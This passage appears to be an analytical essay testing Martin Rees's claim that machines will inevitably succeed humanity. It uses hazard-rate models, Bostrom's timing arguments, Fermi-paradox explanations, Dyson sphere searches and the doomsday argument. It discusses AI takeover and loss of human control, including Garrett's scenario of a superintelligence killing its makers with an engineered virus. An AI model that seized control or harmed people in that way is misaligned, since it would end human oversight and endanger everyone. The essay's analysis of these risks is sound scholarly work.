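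James Lovelock and a colleague calculated in 1982 that a shortage of carbon dioxide would end photosynthesis in 100 million years. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model and found a far longer time. If weathering responds strongly to heat, then in 1.35 billion years carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the usual limit for plants such as maize and sugar cane. Cacti and other plants that use very little of the gas might last 1.84 billion years. If weathering hardly responds, most land plants overheat after 1.68 billion years and the rest after 1.87 billion. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) had already argued that land plants were more likely to die from overheating than from a lack of carbon dioxide. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly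 Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested that result and found that the biosphere will very likely last more than about a billion years.

Animals may have less time than plants. According to *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated Atmosphere* (2021), oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for about 1.08 billion years, and people would suffocate well before it fell that low. In that model, plants starve of carbon dioxide, so oxygen might last longer if plants do. In another climate model, the oceans begin to evaporate in a runaway process after 1.1 billion years. A billion years is therefore a safer round number than two.

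Technology could extend the limit. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, moving the Earth to a wider orbit, and removing matter from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also estimates that surface life has around a billion years left without these measures.

### Rees's millionth

In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, Rees writes that centuries are less than a millionth of the time that lies ahead. A millionth of five billion years is 5,000 years, so his claim holds for any shorter delay. If we count only the billion years when Earth can support people without help, the limit drops to 1,000 years. That is still much longer than his two centuries, or the 69-year gap between the dates AI researchers gave under two wordings of a survey. Lovelock's old figure of 100 million years would have lowered the limit to one century, too short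 for Rees's claim to hold.

A millionth of billions of years is still thousands of years. People have been writing for about 5,000 years, and humanity could wait another 5,000 for machines to succeed it without proving Rees wrong. He points out that farming transformed Earth's vegetation in roughly the last millionth of the planet's history.

### Coming soon and coming at all

Immediately after this comparison, Rees concludes that it is "inevitable that the long-range future lies with machines". But the comparison shows only that machine succession within a few thousand years would be almost immediate on the cosmic calendar, not that it will happen.

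Rees is less certain elsewhere. In Prospect he says the long-term future "probably" lies with electronic life, and in the WorldPost he writes that human follies this century could prevent that future. Even the essay that calls the machine future inevitable raises the possibility that silence will follow our burst of activity, or that the planet will settle into sustainability.

He also writes in Prospect that if monkeys had been typing at random on every planet in the galaxy since the first planets formed, the best they would have produced is a sonnet. A long time makes an event nearly certain only if its yearly chance is large enough and does not fall too quickly, and if nothing else prevents it first.

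### If the yearly chance stays the same

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate h never changes, the chance that the event happens within T years is

1 − exp(−hT)

If machine succession had a 0.01% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening would be about 1% within a century, 63% within 10,000 years and 99.995% within 100,000 years. For the chance to be only 50% over the next five billion years, the annual chance would have to be about one in seven billion.

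This is the best mathematical case for "inevitable", and it works even if the yearly chance is tiny. But a constant rate is a strong assumption, because it means a civilisation that has kept control of its machines for 50,000 years is no better at it than one that has just started.

### If the yearly chance fades

People might become better at keeping control, perhaps by learning to build machines that stay loyal or by ending the rivalry between states. Suppose the rate starts at 0.5% a year and decays over 100 years, which means that after each century it is 37% of what it was before. Adding up the rate over all future time gives 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. The chance that succession ever happens is therefore

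1 − exp(−0.5) = 39%

That chance reaches 27% after one century and barely rises after about five centuries, even if the wait lasts until the stars go out.

The long-run chance of succession depends on how the rate falls. If it falls to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, the yearly rates add up without limit. The chance of succession then reaches 90% after about 10,000 years and 99% after a million. A rate that stops falling at one in a million a year also makes succession nearly certain over five billion years. To stay in control indefinitely, people would have to keep improving their safeguards fast enough that the remaining danger practically vanished.

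### If something else happens first

Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse for good, or people could set up a lasting bar to machine rule. These and machine succession are competing outcomes, provided that "extinction" means extinction without machine successors. Let m be the yearly rate of succession, x the rate of extinction or lasting collapse, and b the rate at which people establish a lasting bar. If these rates stay constant, the chance that succession is what eventually happens is

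m / (m + x + b)

If succession has a rate of 0.5% and its two rival outcomes have rates of 0.1% each, the chance that succession happens first is 71%. If all three rates are equal, the chance is 33%. The formula doesn't include the number of years, because more time makes it more certain that one of the outcomes will happen but doesn't change how likely succession is relative to its rivals.

Dividing all three rates by a thousand would therefore leave the 71% unchanged but lengthen the average wait from 143 years to 143,000, which is still only about a 35,000th of five billion years. With constant rates, the average wait is the same whichever outcome comes, so succession, if it came at all, would come soon on this scale.

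The table compares these assumptions. In its third row, extinction and a lasting bar each have a rate of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly rate of succession | Chance within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 100,000 years | Within 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, constant | 1% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5%, constant | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5%, constant, with two rivals | 36% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
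| 0.5%, decaying over 100 years | 27% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5%, falling to a half, a third, a quarter | 29% | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Rees's claim that organic intelligence is a brief phase is more likely to be true than his claim about machines, since extinction would also make that phase brief. Human rule ends by succession or extinction in 86% of cases in the third row, and in 67% when the three rates are equal.

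### What each side assumes

Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable holds only if the rate of succession does not fade quickly and the rates of extinction and of a lasting bar are negligible. His argument that nobody speaks for all of humanity is a reason to think a bar is unlikely, but it doesn't help rule out extinction. People who expect AI to kill everyone and then break down assume that the extinction rate, x, is large, at least for the next few decades.

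Keeping AI under human control requires either a lasting barrier to losing control or a yearly risk of losing it that falls quickly. Altman and Brockman's proposal to raise the limits on AI only as safety improves could make the risk fall in this way. Boudry's picture of obedient AIs hunting down feral ones is harder to extend over long periods, because it needs people's chance of losing that arms race to keep shrinking. If they had a constant 99.99% chance of winning each year, they would almost certainly lose within 100,000 years.

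Someone who thinks, as Penrose does, that machines can never match human thought sets m at zero, so allowing more time does not raise the chance of succession. Anyone who gives that view a 20% chance of being right cannot consistently put the chance of succession above 80%, even over five billion years.

### Whether a bar could last

A bar would need a failure rate of about one in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No human institution has a record close to that. The Catholic Church has lasted about 2,000 years, and by Laplace's rule, used earlier to estimate the odds of human-level AI, an institution that old has a 0.2% chance of lasting another million. Even this estimate is generous, because the Church is one of the few institutions that have survived so long.

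The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, nevertheless worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without this reluctance, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades. Under a tightly enforced global regime, nobody could continue the work elsewhere. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

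The same paper describes several ways a ban could fail. Developers might move to uncooperative states or work in secret, and governments that signed the agreement might cheat. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving until superintelligence ran on ordinary consumer hardware, which no inspector could control. Preventing this would require limits on computers as well as on AI. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism.

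A bar that eventually breaks mostly delays succession. The earlier rates gave succession a 71% chance. If bars also fail at 1% a year, the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, and people can try again after each failure, that chance rises to 82%, because most bars break before extinction occurs.

Advanced AI might make a ban last much longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years or longer, because it can copy its goals exactly and restore any copy that goes wrong. But machines that enforced a ban no human could repeal would have the final say on a very important matter, which looks like machine succession. If people could repeal the ban, a later generation might. A simple device that blocked advanced AI and did nothing else would be a borderline case, since people would still decide everything else.

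### A human civilisation in a million years

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old. If we faced the same extinction risk, about one in a million each year, we would have a 37% chance of surviving another million years and a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million. Our risk could be lower because we live on every continent and might learn to deflect asteroids, or higher because, unlike other mammals, we can build nuclear weapons and engineer a plague.

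Spreading to other planets would protect people against a disaster on any one of them, but it would also make a ban on machine rule harder to enforce. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a government on Earth could not inspect a laboratory there in time to stop a violation.

Humans would also change. Rees quotes Darwin's remark that no living species will preserve its "unaltered likeness" into the distant future. But if our descendants stayed organic and still made the decisions, machines would not have succeeded humanity.

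It therefore seems quite plausible that a human-run civilisation could last another several thousand years, about as long as civilisation has lasted already. Lasting millions of years is much less plausible, though nobody can rule it out. To stay on Earth after about a billion years, people would also need to shade it from the Sun or widen its orbit, and it is hard to imagine them moving a planet without very capable machines.

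### Why the date still matters

At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 26 billion people would be born during a two-century delay, more than three times the number alive now. Someone who is thirty today would probably live to see machine succession in 2050 but not in 2250.

A delay also gives people time to change the rates. Suppose that succession, extinction and a lasting bar are equally likely, and that better preparation halves the rate of extinction. The chance that extinction is the eventual outcome then falls from 33% to 20%. The chance of surviving into the billions of years ahead could therefore depend on what people do in the next few decades. Rees helped found a group in Cambridge that studies extreme risks, and thinks such groups will have been worthwhile if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by one part in a thousand.

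### What a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of what humanity loses by waiting. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 biological people. Humanity would then lose more than 10^13 potential lives for every second it delays settling them. If computers ran the minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. This assumes that machines around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human mind needs 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range.

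Despite what is lost through delay, Bostrom concludes that avoiding disaster matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up little of the time available, whereas a disaster could lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the usable time is a billion years, 1% of it is ten million. Many people now use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss of the whole future rather than what is lost through delay, as *Astronomical waste* explains.

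The argument supports a long pause but not a permanent ban, which would lose nearly everything Bostrom wants to protect. The argument assumes that settling other stars is possible and that the settlers' lives would be worth living.

### What a delay costs people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations out of the calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

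(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make the launch safer. Let d0 be the yearly death rate today (1/40), d1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best wait, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p(d0 + r) / (d0 − d1)]

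If the formula gives a negative number, an immediate launch is best for living people. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, r is 0.105. At that rate, a risk that starts at 20% justifies waiting about eight months, and one that starts at 50% justifies waiting about nine years. After either wait, the launch would have roughly a 19% chance of killing everyone.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers humanity's survival instead. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety work reduces the risk of the launch by more than other dangers add. Suppose the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. The best wait is then 29 years, by which time the risk of the launch is under 1%. The difference between eight months and 29 years comes entirely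 from whether the calculation counts the remaining years of living people or the survival of humanity.

Bostrom tries many refinements, and most favour a delay of no more than a few years. He suggests moving quickly until human-level AI exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers would learn most from testing the actual system. He also says the analysis alone does not support any policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

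The paper has angered some readers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* fears that people will quote the calculation to support acceleration, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile.

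The 97% figure also depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His refined models account for this, and the best wait in them is somewhat longer. They still leave out the loss of people's children and everything they had worked for, which many people would mind most.

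### Objections to giving the far future so much weight

One objection to *Astronomical Waste* is that failing to create people harms nobody, because nobody exists to miss out. Bostrom accepts that on this view extinction would be a terrible disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty or disease, unless people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the cosmic future. But the view also gives us no reason to avoid creating people whose lives would be miserable, unless it treats suffering differently from happiness.

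Economists often give future benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a life today, and the billions of years ahead barely matter. Discounting makes sense for money because people can invest it, but it is harder to defend for lives, since pain will hurt as much in a thousand years as it does now.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, based on hazard rates. If humanity faces a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, its expected future is 1/0.001, or 1,000 years. Preventing one disaster this year would then save about a thousand years of human life on average, instead of billions. The future is astronomically valuable only if the risk later falls almost to zero and stays there. People who value the future this highly often expect that to happen, perhaps because humanity will spread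 to other planets or because AI will protect it. Their case therefore depends on the same sort of fading hazard rate that lasting human control requires.

It may also be impossible to tell whether an action helps. A pause in AI development might give researchers time to make AI safe, or it might move the work into secret military programmes. If the future contains 10^38 potential lives, even a tiny effect on the chance of reaching it outweighs anything that happens to people now. The argument could therefore appear to justify imposing great hardship on them, but misjudging an action's effect would do harm on the same scale.

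## What the silent sky and our own place in time suggest

Ćirković and Bradbury cite calculations that the galaxy's Earth-like planets began forming more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of about 6.4 billion years, nearly 2 billion more than Earth's. If intelligent life is common, much of it should have started long before us, and some civilisations may already have gone through the change that Rees predicts for humanity. Astronomers can look for signs of such civilisations.

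### Why any aliens we find would probably be machines

Rees and Livio argue mainly from timing in Scientific American. Life on other planets is very unlikely to have developed in step with ours. A younger planet, or one where life evolved more slowly, would have no technology to detect, while life around an older star could have had a head start of a billion years. We would have to be lucky to detect a civilisation during the few thousand years when it had technology but was still organic.

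The number of civilisations of any kind that exist at once is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. Suppose that 1% of civilisations become machine-based and then last a billion years, while the biological phase lasts a thousand. Once there has been enough time for machine civilisations to accumulate, the ratio of machine to biological civilisations is

(0.01 × 1,000,000,000) / 1,000 = 10,000

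In this example, an astronomer who detected a civilisation at random would almost certainly find machines. But only 1 in 100 civilisations ever becomes machine-based, so a species at our stage would have a 1% chance of doing so. Similarly, long-stay patients can fill most of a hospital's beds on any given day even if nearly everyone admitted goes home the next morning.

With these lifetimes, machine civilisations would be as common as biological ones even if only one civilisation in a million made the transition. Detecting an electronic alien would therefore prove that the transition is possible, but not that it is likely for us.

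In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) tried to account for the uncertainty in all these numbers by drawing each factor in the Drake equation at random from a wide range. He repeated this 100,000 times for both biological and artificial intelligence. He assumed that building an AI able to communicate between the stars is as hard as developing interstellar communication itself, which between 1% and 100% of intelligent species manage. The table gives his results for the Milky Way.

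| Median lifetime of biological civilisations | Median lifetime of artificial ones | AI dominates | Biological intelligence dominates | Neither is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75% | 3% | 22% |

In the second row, biological civilisations are about a hundred times as numerous as artificial ones, yet AI still dominates more often. De Visscher assumes that AI would spread faster, so he counts it as dominant whenever the galaxy contains at least one artificial civilisation. He also chose the probability that a species builds such an AI, so we cannot use the simulation to estimate that probability for humans.

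### What searches have found

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Haqq-Misra and Baum estimate in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that a civilisation would need 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so there has been time for this at least a hundred times over.

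Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect starlight. Most of that energy would end up as waste heat, whatever the civilisation used it for, so the star would look unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers can search for these "Dyson spheres" without knowing how aliens think or communicate. If a civilisation enclosed most of the stars in its galaxy, the whole galaxy would glow in the infrared.

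Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared (*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, 2015). They also describe earlier searches for Dyson spheres around individual stars. A Swedish-led programme has since searched far more stars. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) set limits on how common partial Dyson spheres could be, and *Project Hephaistos* (2024) identified candidates.

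| Targets | Result |
|---|---|
| 545 stars within about 80 light years (Jugaku and Nishimura, up to 2004) | No nearly complete Dyson spheres |
| 11,000 infrared sources (Carrigan, 2009) | A few weak candidates, the best of them mostly typical of dusty stars |
| About 100,000 galaxies (2015) | None turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, 50 bright enough to be turning over half |
| 270,000 stars within about 330 light years (2022) | At most about 2 in 100,000 could have a warm Dyson sphere that captures 90% of their light |
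| 290 million stars within about 16,000 light years (2022) | At most about 8 in 10,000 could have one |
| 5 million stars within about 1,000 light years (2024) | Seven candidates for partial Dyson spheres |

The galaxy search gives the strongest result. If the sample is representative, finding none in 100,000 galaxies means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 contain a civilisation using nearly all the starlight. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), an earlier paper from the same project, concluded that civilisations on this scale are very rare in the local universe. The 50 galaxies where a civilisation might be using more than half the starlight include Arp 220, where dust heated by newly formed stars is a natural alternative explanation.

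The survey's limits for stars still leave room for many Dyson spheres in the Milky Way. Eight in 10,000 of 290 million stars is about 230,000. Dust around stars also glows in the infrared, and WISE could not detect fainter sources at large distances.

The seven candidates now look much less promising. All are small, cool stars called M dwarfs. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars were ordinary and showed no sign of the youth that would have explained the dust. Then Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to photograph two of them and found a dusty galaxy billions of light years behind each, about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the star on the sky. A Dyson sphere would have been more than ten times too small to show up as a separate object.

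WISE had blurred each star and galaxy together. About 12 stars in every million have a suitable galaxy inside the blur. The 2024 search applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because of a galaxy behind them. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 false alarms. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic too, because other checks would have removed many of these cases. But they think faint background galaxies could explain all seven candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports radio sources slightly offset from three of the other candidates. This also suggests galaxies, since M dwarfs rarely produce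 detectable radio waves.

None of these searches would detect machines that used a thousandth of their star's light. The silence is good evidence against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but much weaker evidence against those that use far less.

### How much the silence proves

The silent sky is evidence against expanding machines only if there were other civilisations that could have built them. Suppose you think it equally likely that a thousand other civilisations arose in our galaxy long ago or that none did. Independently, you think it equally likely that every civilisation has a 1% chance of producing machines that visibly fill the galaxy or that none has any chance. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%.

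The silence practically eliminates one of the four possibilities, that many other civilisations exist and can produce such machines. If a thousand civilisations each had a 1% chance of filling the galaxy, the chance that all of them would fail is only 0.004% (0.99^1,000). The other three possibilities remain equally likely, so the probability that civilisations can produce such machines falls from 50% to 33%. If you had started out 90% sure that nobody else was out there, it would have fallen only to 47%.

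An observer selection effect also biases this evidence, because people can gather evidence only where and when they exist. If alien machines had taken over the Earth a hundred million years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. Any species that asks Fermi's question is therefore likely to find its own planet untouched, however common such machines are elsewhere. This weakens the evidence from our own galaxy. It matters less for the 100,000 other galaxies, because machines could have filled one of those without affecting us.

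What the silence implies for our own future depends on the explanation for it.

| Explanation | Odds that a machine successor lasts | Odds that it expands |
|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is rare | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI ends civilisations | Much lower | Much lower |
| Machines remain tools | Much lower | Much lower |
| Machine civilisations stay at home | Unchanged | Lower |
| Machine civilisations soon become undetectable | Unchanged | Unchanged |
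| Expanding civilisations have not reached us yet | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless quiet civilisations are common |

### If life is rare

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silent sky may need no explanation. People usually put a single guess for each factor into the Drake equation and get a large number of civilisations, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. Suppose the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and life starts on either one in a thousand of them or one in 10^20, with equal probability. The expected number of planets with life is then 5 million, but there is a 50% chance that ours is the only one.

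When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord combined estimates from the scientific literature in this way, about 30% of the combinations implied that we are alone in the Milky Way, according to De Visscher. An empty sky is therefore not very surprising. They conclude that it gives us no reason to be pessimistic about human survival, because whatever made life or intelligence rare is already in our past.

They also point out that a disaster would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence. Even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could fill the galaxy.

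Finding life that had started independently on Mars, for example, could weaken the argument from rarity. It would suggest that life begins easily, and that the main obstacles come later and perhaps still lie ahead of us.

### If AI ends civilisations

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, puts the obstacle just ahead of us. He suggests that AI develops so much faster than space travel that civilisations collapse before they can settle other planets. Rival states might let AI weapons escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus. Garrett estimates that a civilisation then lasts only 100 to 200 years after it begins to communicate by radio. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the number of such civilisations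 in the galaxy is

N = 0.01 × L

where L is their lifetime in years. That gives one or two at a time, few enough for radio searches to have missed them.

But the sky would be just as silent if life and intelligence were a thousand times rarer than Garrett assumes, because there would then be only about one civilisation at a time even if each lasted 100,000 years. His explanation also requires the machines to perish along with their makers. Garrett says that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so a superintelligence that killed its makers and survived would make the silence harder to explain. An AI might well destroy its makers before it could run without them, but this would have to happen almost everywhere to explain the silence.

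*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that populations dwindle and machines remain tools. It argues that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But machines could copy themselves and travel without being conscious, so the silent sky is weak evidence about consciousness in particular.

### If machine civilisations are quiet

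Rees and Livio think that electronic beings could last a billion years without attracting attention. Since natural selection would not have shaped them, they need not be expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) develops this idea by contrasting an "empire-state" that keeps colonising with a "city-state" that stays compact and improves what it has. Ćirković argues that people expand largely for biological reasons, such as having children and competing for territory, which would not drive machines. Spreading out would also slow a civilisation's thinking, because signals between its parts would take years. The civilisation would not have to leave when its star burned out, either. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the star's remains could supply at least ten times as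 much.

This may describe many machine civilisations, but the explanation works only if nearly all of them behave this way. If one in a thousand preferred to expand, it could fill the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum partly answer this objection by suggesting that rapid growth may be unsustainable, so civilisations that expand too fast collapse. Their argument is more convincing against fast expansion than against slow expansion.

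Ivliev (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that machines would have good reasons to expand slowly, such as keeping copies of their knowledge safe from local disasters. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what 1,200 American households use in a year. It could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev concludes that no civilisation capable of this arose within reach of us.

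His figures make expansion look as if it would take little energy, but they leave out any losses at launch and the energy needed to slow the probe down. His conclusion has a bigger problem. He expects the probes to be small and hard to notice, and nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly for such objects, so we cannot be sure that none are here.

### If we could no longer detect them

A year after blaming AI for the silence, Garrett proposed almost the opposite. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that civilisations may survive for ages but use technology that we can detect for only a short time. Suppose a technology becomes detectable from another star, improves a million-fold and then gives way to something we cannot recognise. A million-fold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so

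years of detectability ≈ 20 × doubling time in years

If technology doubles in capability every century, the window lasts about 2,000 years. It shrinks to 500 years if each doubling takes 25 years, and to 20 if machines cut the doubling time to one year. Human broadcasting has already gone from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak, directional ones within about 50 years. Rees and Livio add that well-compressed signals look very much like noise.

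The model works better for radio than for heat. A civilisation that uses a star's energy must give off waste heat, however advanced it is, unless it has found physics we don't know, so Garrett recommends looking for it. His model also assumes steady exponential progress, and a civilisation might keep an old beacon running for thousands of years after it stopped using radio itself.

### If expanding civilisations have not reached us yet

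*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If our evolution required several very unlikely steps, advanced life should mostly appear on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there were fewer than three such steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

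*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* explains our early arrival in the universe by supposing that "loud" civilisations expand and visibly change the space they occupy, so species like ours cannot evolve there later. It estimates that these civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and could meet us in 200 million to 2 billion years.

We might not see an expanding civilisation coming. Suppose one began expanding towards us from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its first light would reach us after a billion years and the civilisation itself only 110 million years later, so the sky would look empty for most of the time before it arrived.

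Loud civilisations need not be machines, but machines would find the journeys easier, so this explanation fits Rees's view better than most. But if loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones like ours, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes loud. So either our galaxy has been almost empty of civilisations, or our own chance of expanding is very small.

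### Gott's estimate

Our place in time may also be evidence of how long humanity will last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated this from our species' age alone. If the present is not special, there is a 95% chance we are living in the middle 95% of our species' existence. At the start of that middle part, 2.5% of the total has passed and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. Taking our species to be 200,000 years old, Gott concluded with 95% confidence that it would last at least another 5,100 years but no more than another 7.8 million.

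The same reasoning leads to nearly the same formula as Laplace's rule. The chance that something T years old will end within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

If human-run civilisation is as old as writing, about 5,000 years, the formula gives it about a 4% chance of ending within the next two centuries, which is Rees's timescale. But electronic computers are about 80 years old, so the same formula gives them a 71% chance of disappearing in that time. Hardly anyone would believe that, because we know more about computers than their age. We also know more about civilisation, including that people are now trying to build superintelligence.

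*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) reports the objection that Gott's assumption of typicality is unsupported. The assumption is reasonable for someone who comes across a thing at a random moment and knows nothing else about it, but we are not in that situation. Gott's estimate is also about how long our species will survive, and our species could survive under machine rule.

### The doomsday argument

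A related argument uses the number of people instead of years. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* credits it to the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, and says Gott and Holger Nielsen reached similar ideas independently. It relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among.

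Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, explains it with an urn. Suppose an urn contains either ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number seven. You should strongly suspect that there are only ten, because drawing a seven is 100,000 times as likely from the urn with ten.

Now replace the balls with people in order of birth. About 120 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the total number who will ever live is either 2 × 10^11 or 2 × 10^14. The chance of having your particular place in the order is one in 2 × 10^11 in the first case and one in 2 × 10^14 in the second. Your place therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of

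(2 × 10^14) / (2 × 10^11) = 1,000

If you had given the smaller total only a 1% chance beforehand, you should now give it about 91%. At 130 million births a year, the remaining 80 billion people would all be born within roughly 600 years.

If future machines count as observers, the argument is evidence against Rees's forecast. A machine civilisation that lasted billions of years could contain far more minds than have lived so far, and it would be odd to find ourselves among the first. *Forecast for the Next Eon* discusses counting moments of experience instead of individuals, since future observers may live longer and think faster. A machine that lived for a million years at a thousand times human speed would then count as much as 12.5 million people who each lived to 80. Counting this way makes a long machine future look even less likely.

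### Replies to the doomsday argument

One reply adds the self-indication assumption, according to which your existence is evidence that there are many observers. If a world has a thousand times as many people, you have a thousand times as many chances to be one of them. This favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, which exactly cancels the shift towards the smaller one and returns you to the 1% you started with.

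Suppose two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepted the self-indication assumption would be practically certain of that theory before anyone did an experiment. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes that the doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, because it produces near-certainty about distant times that nobody has observed. The overconfidence of the self-indication assumption is therefore a poor reason to rely on the assumption behind the doomsday argument.

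Another reply is that nobody knows which reference class to use. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal asks how much our descendants could change and still belong to the class. If people with computers implanted in their brains did not belong, the argument would not reduce their chances of colonising the galaxy. Neal also applies the argument in reverse. If you knew how many people would be born after you, but not how many had been born before, the same logic would change your estimate of how many people had lived in the past, though that seems a question to settle with archaeological evidence.

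*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument with an analogy from geography. Its author was born at about 56° north, and could compare that latitude with the birthplaces of Scots, Europeans or everyone in the world. Each comparison gives a reasonable estimate of the size of that group, so the argument can work with more than one group. This is a fair answer to the charge that the choice of group is arbitrary, but it means that each estimate applies only to the group chosen. Counting humans lets us estimate how many humans there will be, but not how many machines will follow them.

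On that reading, the doomsday argument fits machine succession quite well, because the total number of humans would stay small if machines replaced them within a few centuries. People who treat the argument as a forecast of catastrophe assume either that nothing comes after us or that whatever does would have to belong to our reference class.

Machines that were not conscious would presumably not count as observers, since they would have no experiences. A civilisation of such machines could last for billions of years without adding any observers, so our early place among observers would not be evidence against it.
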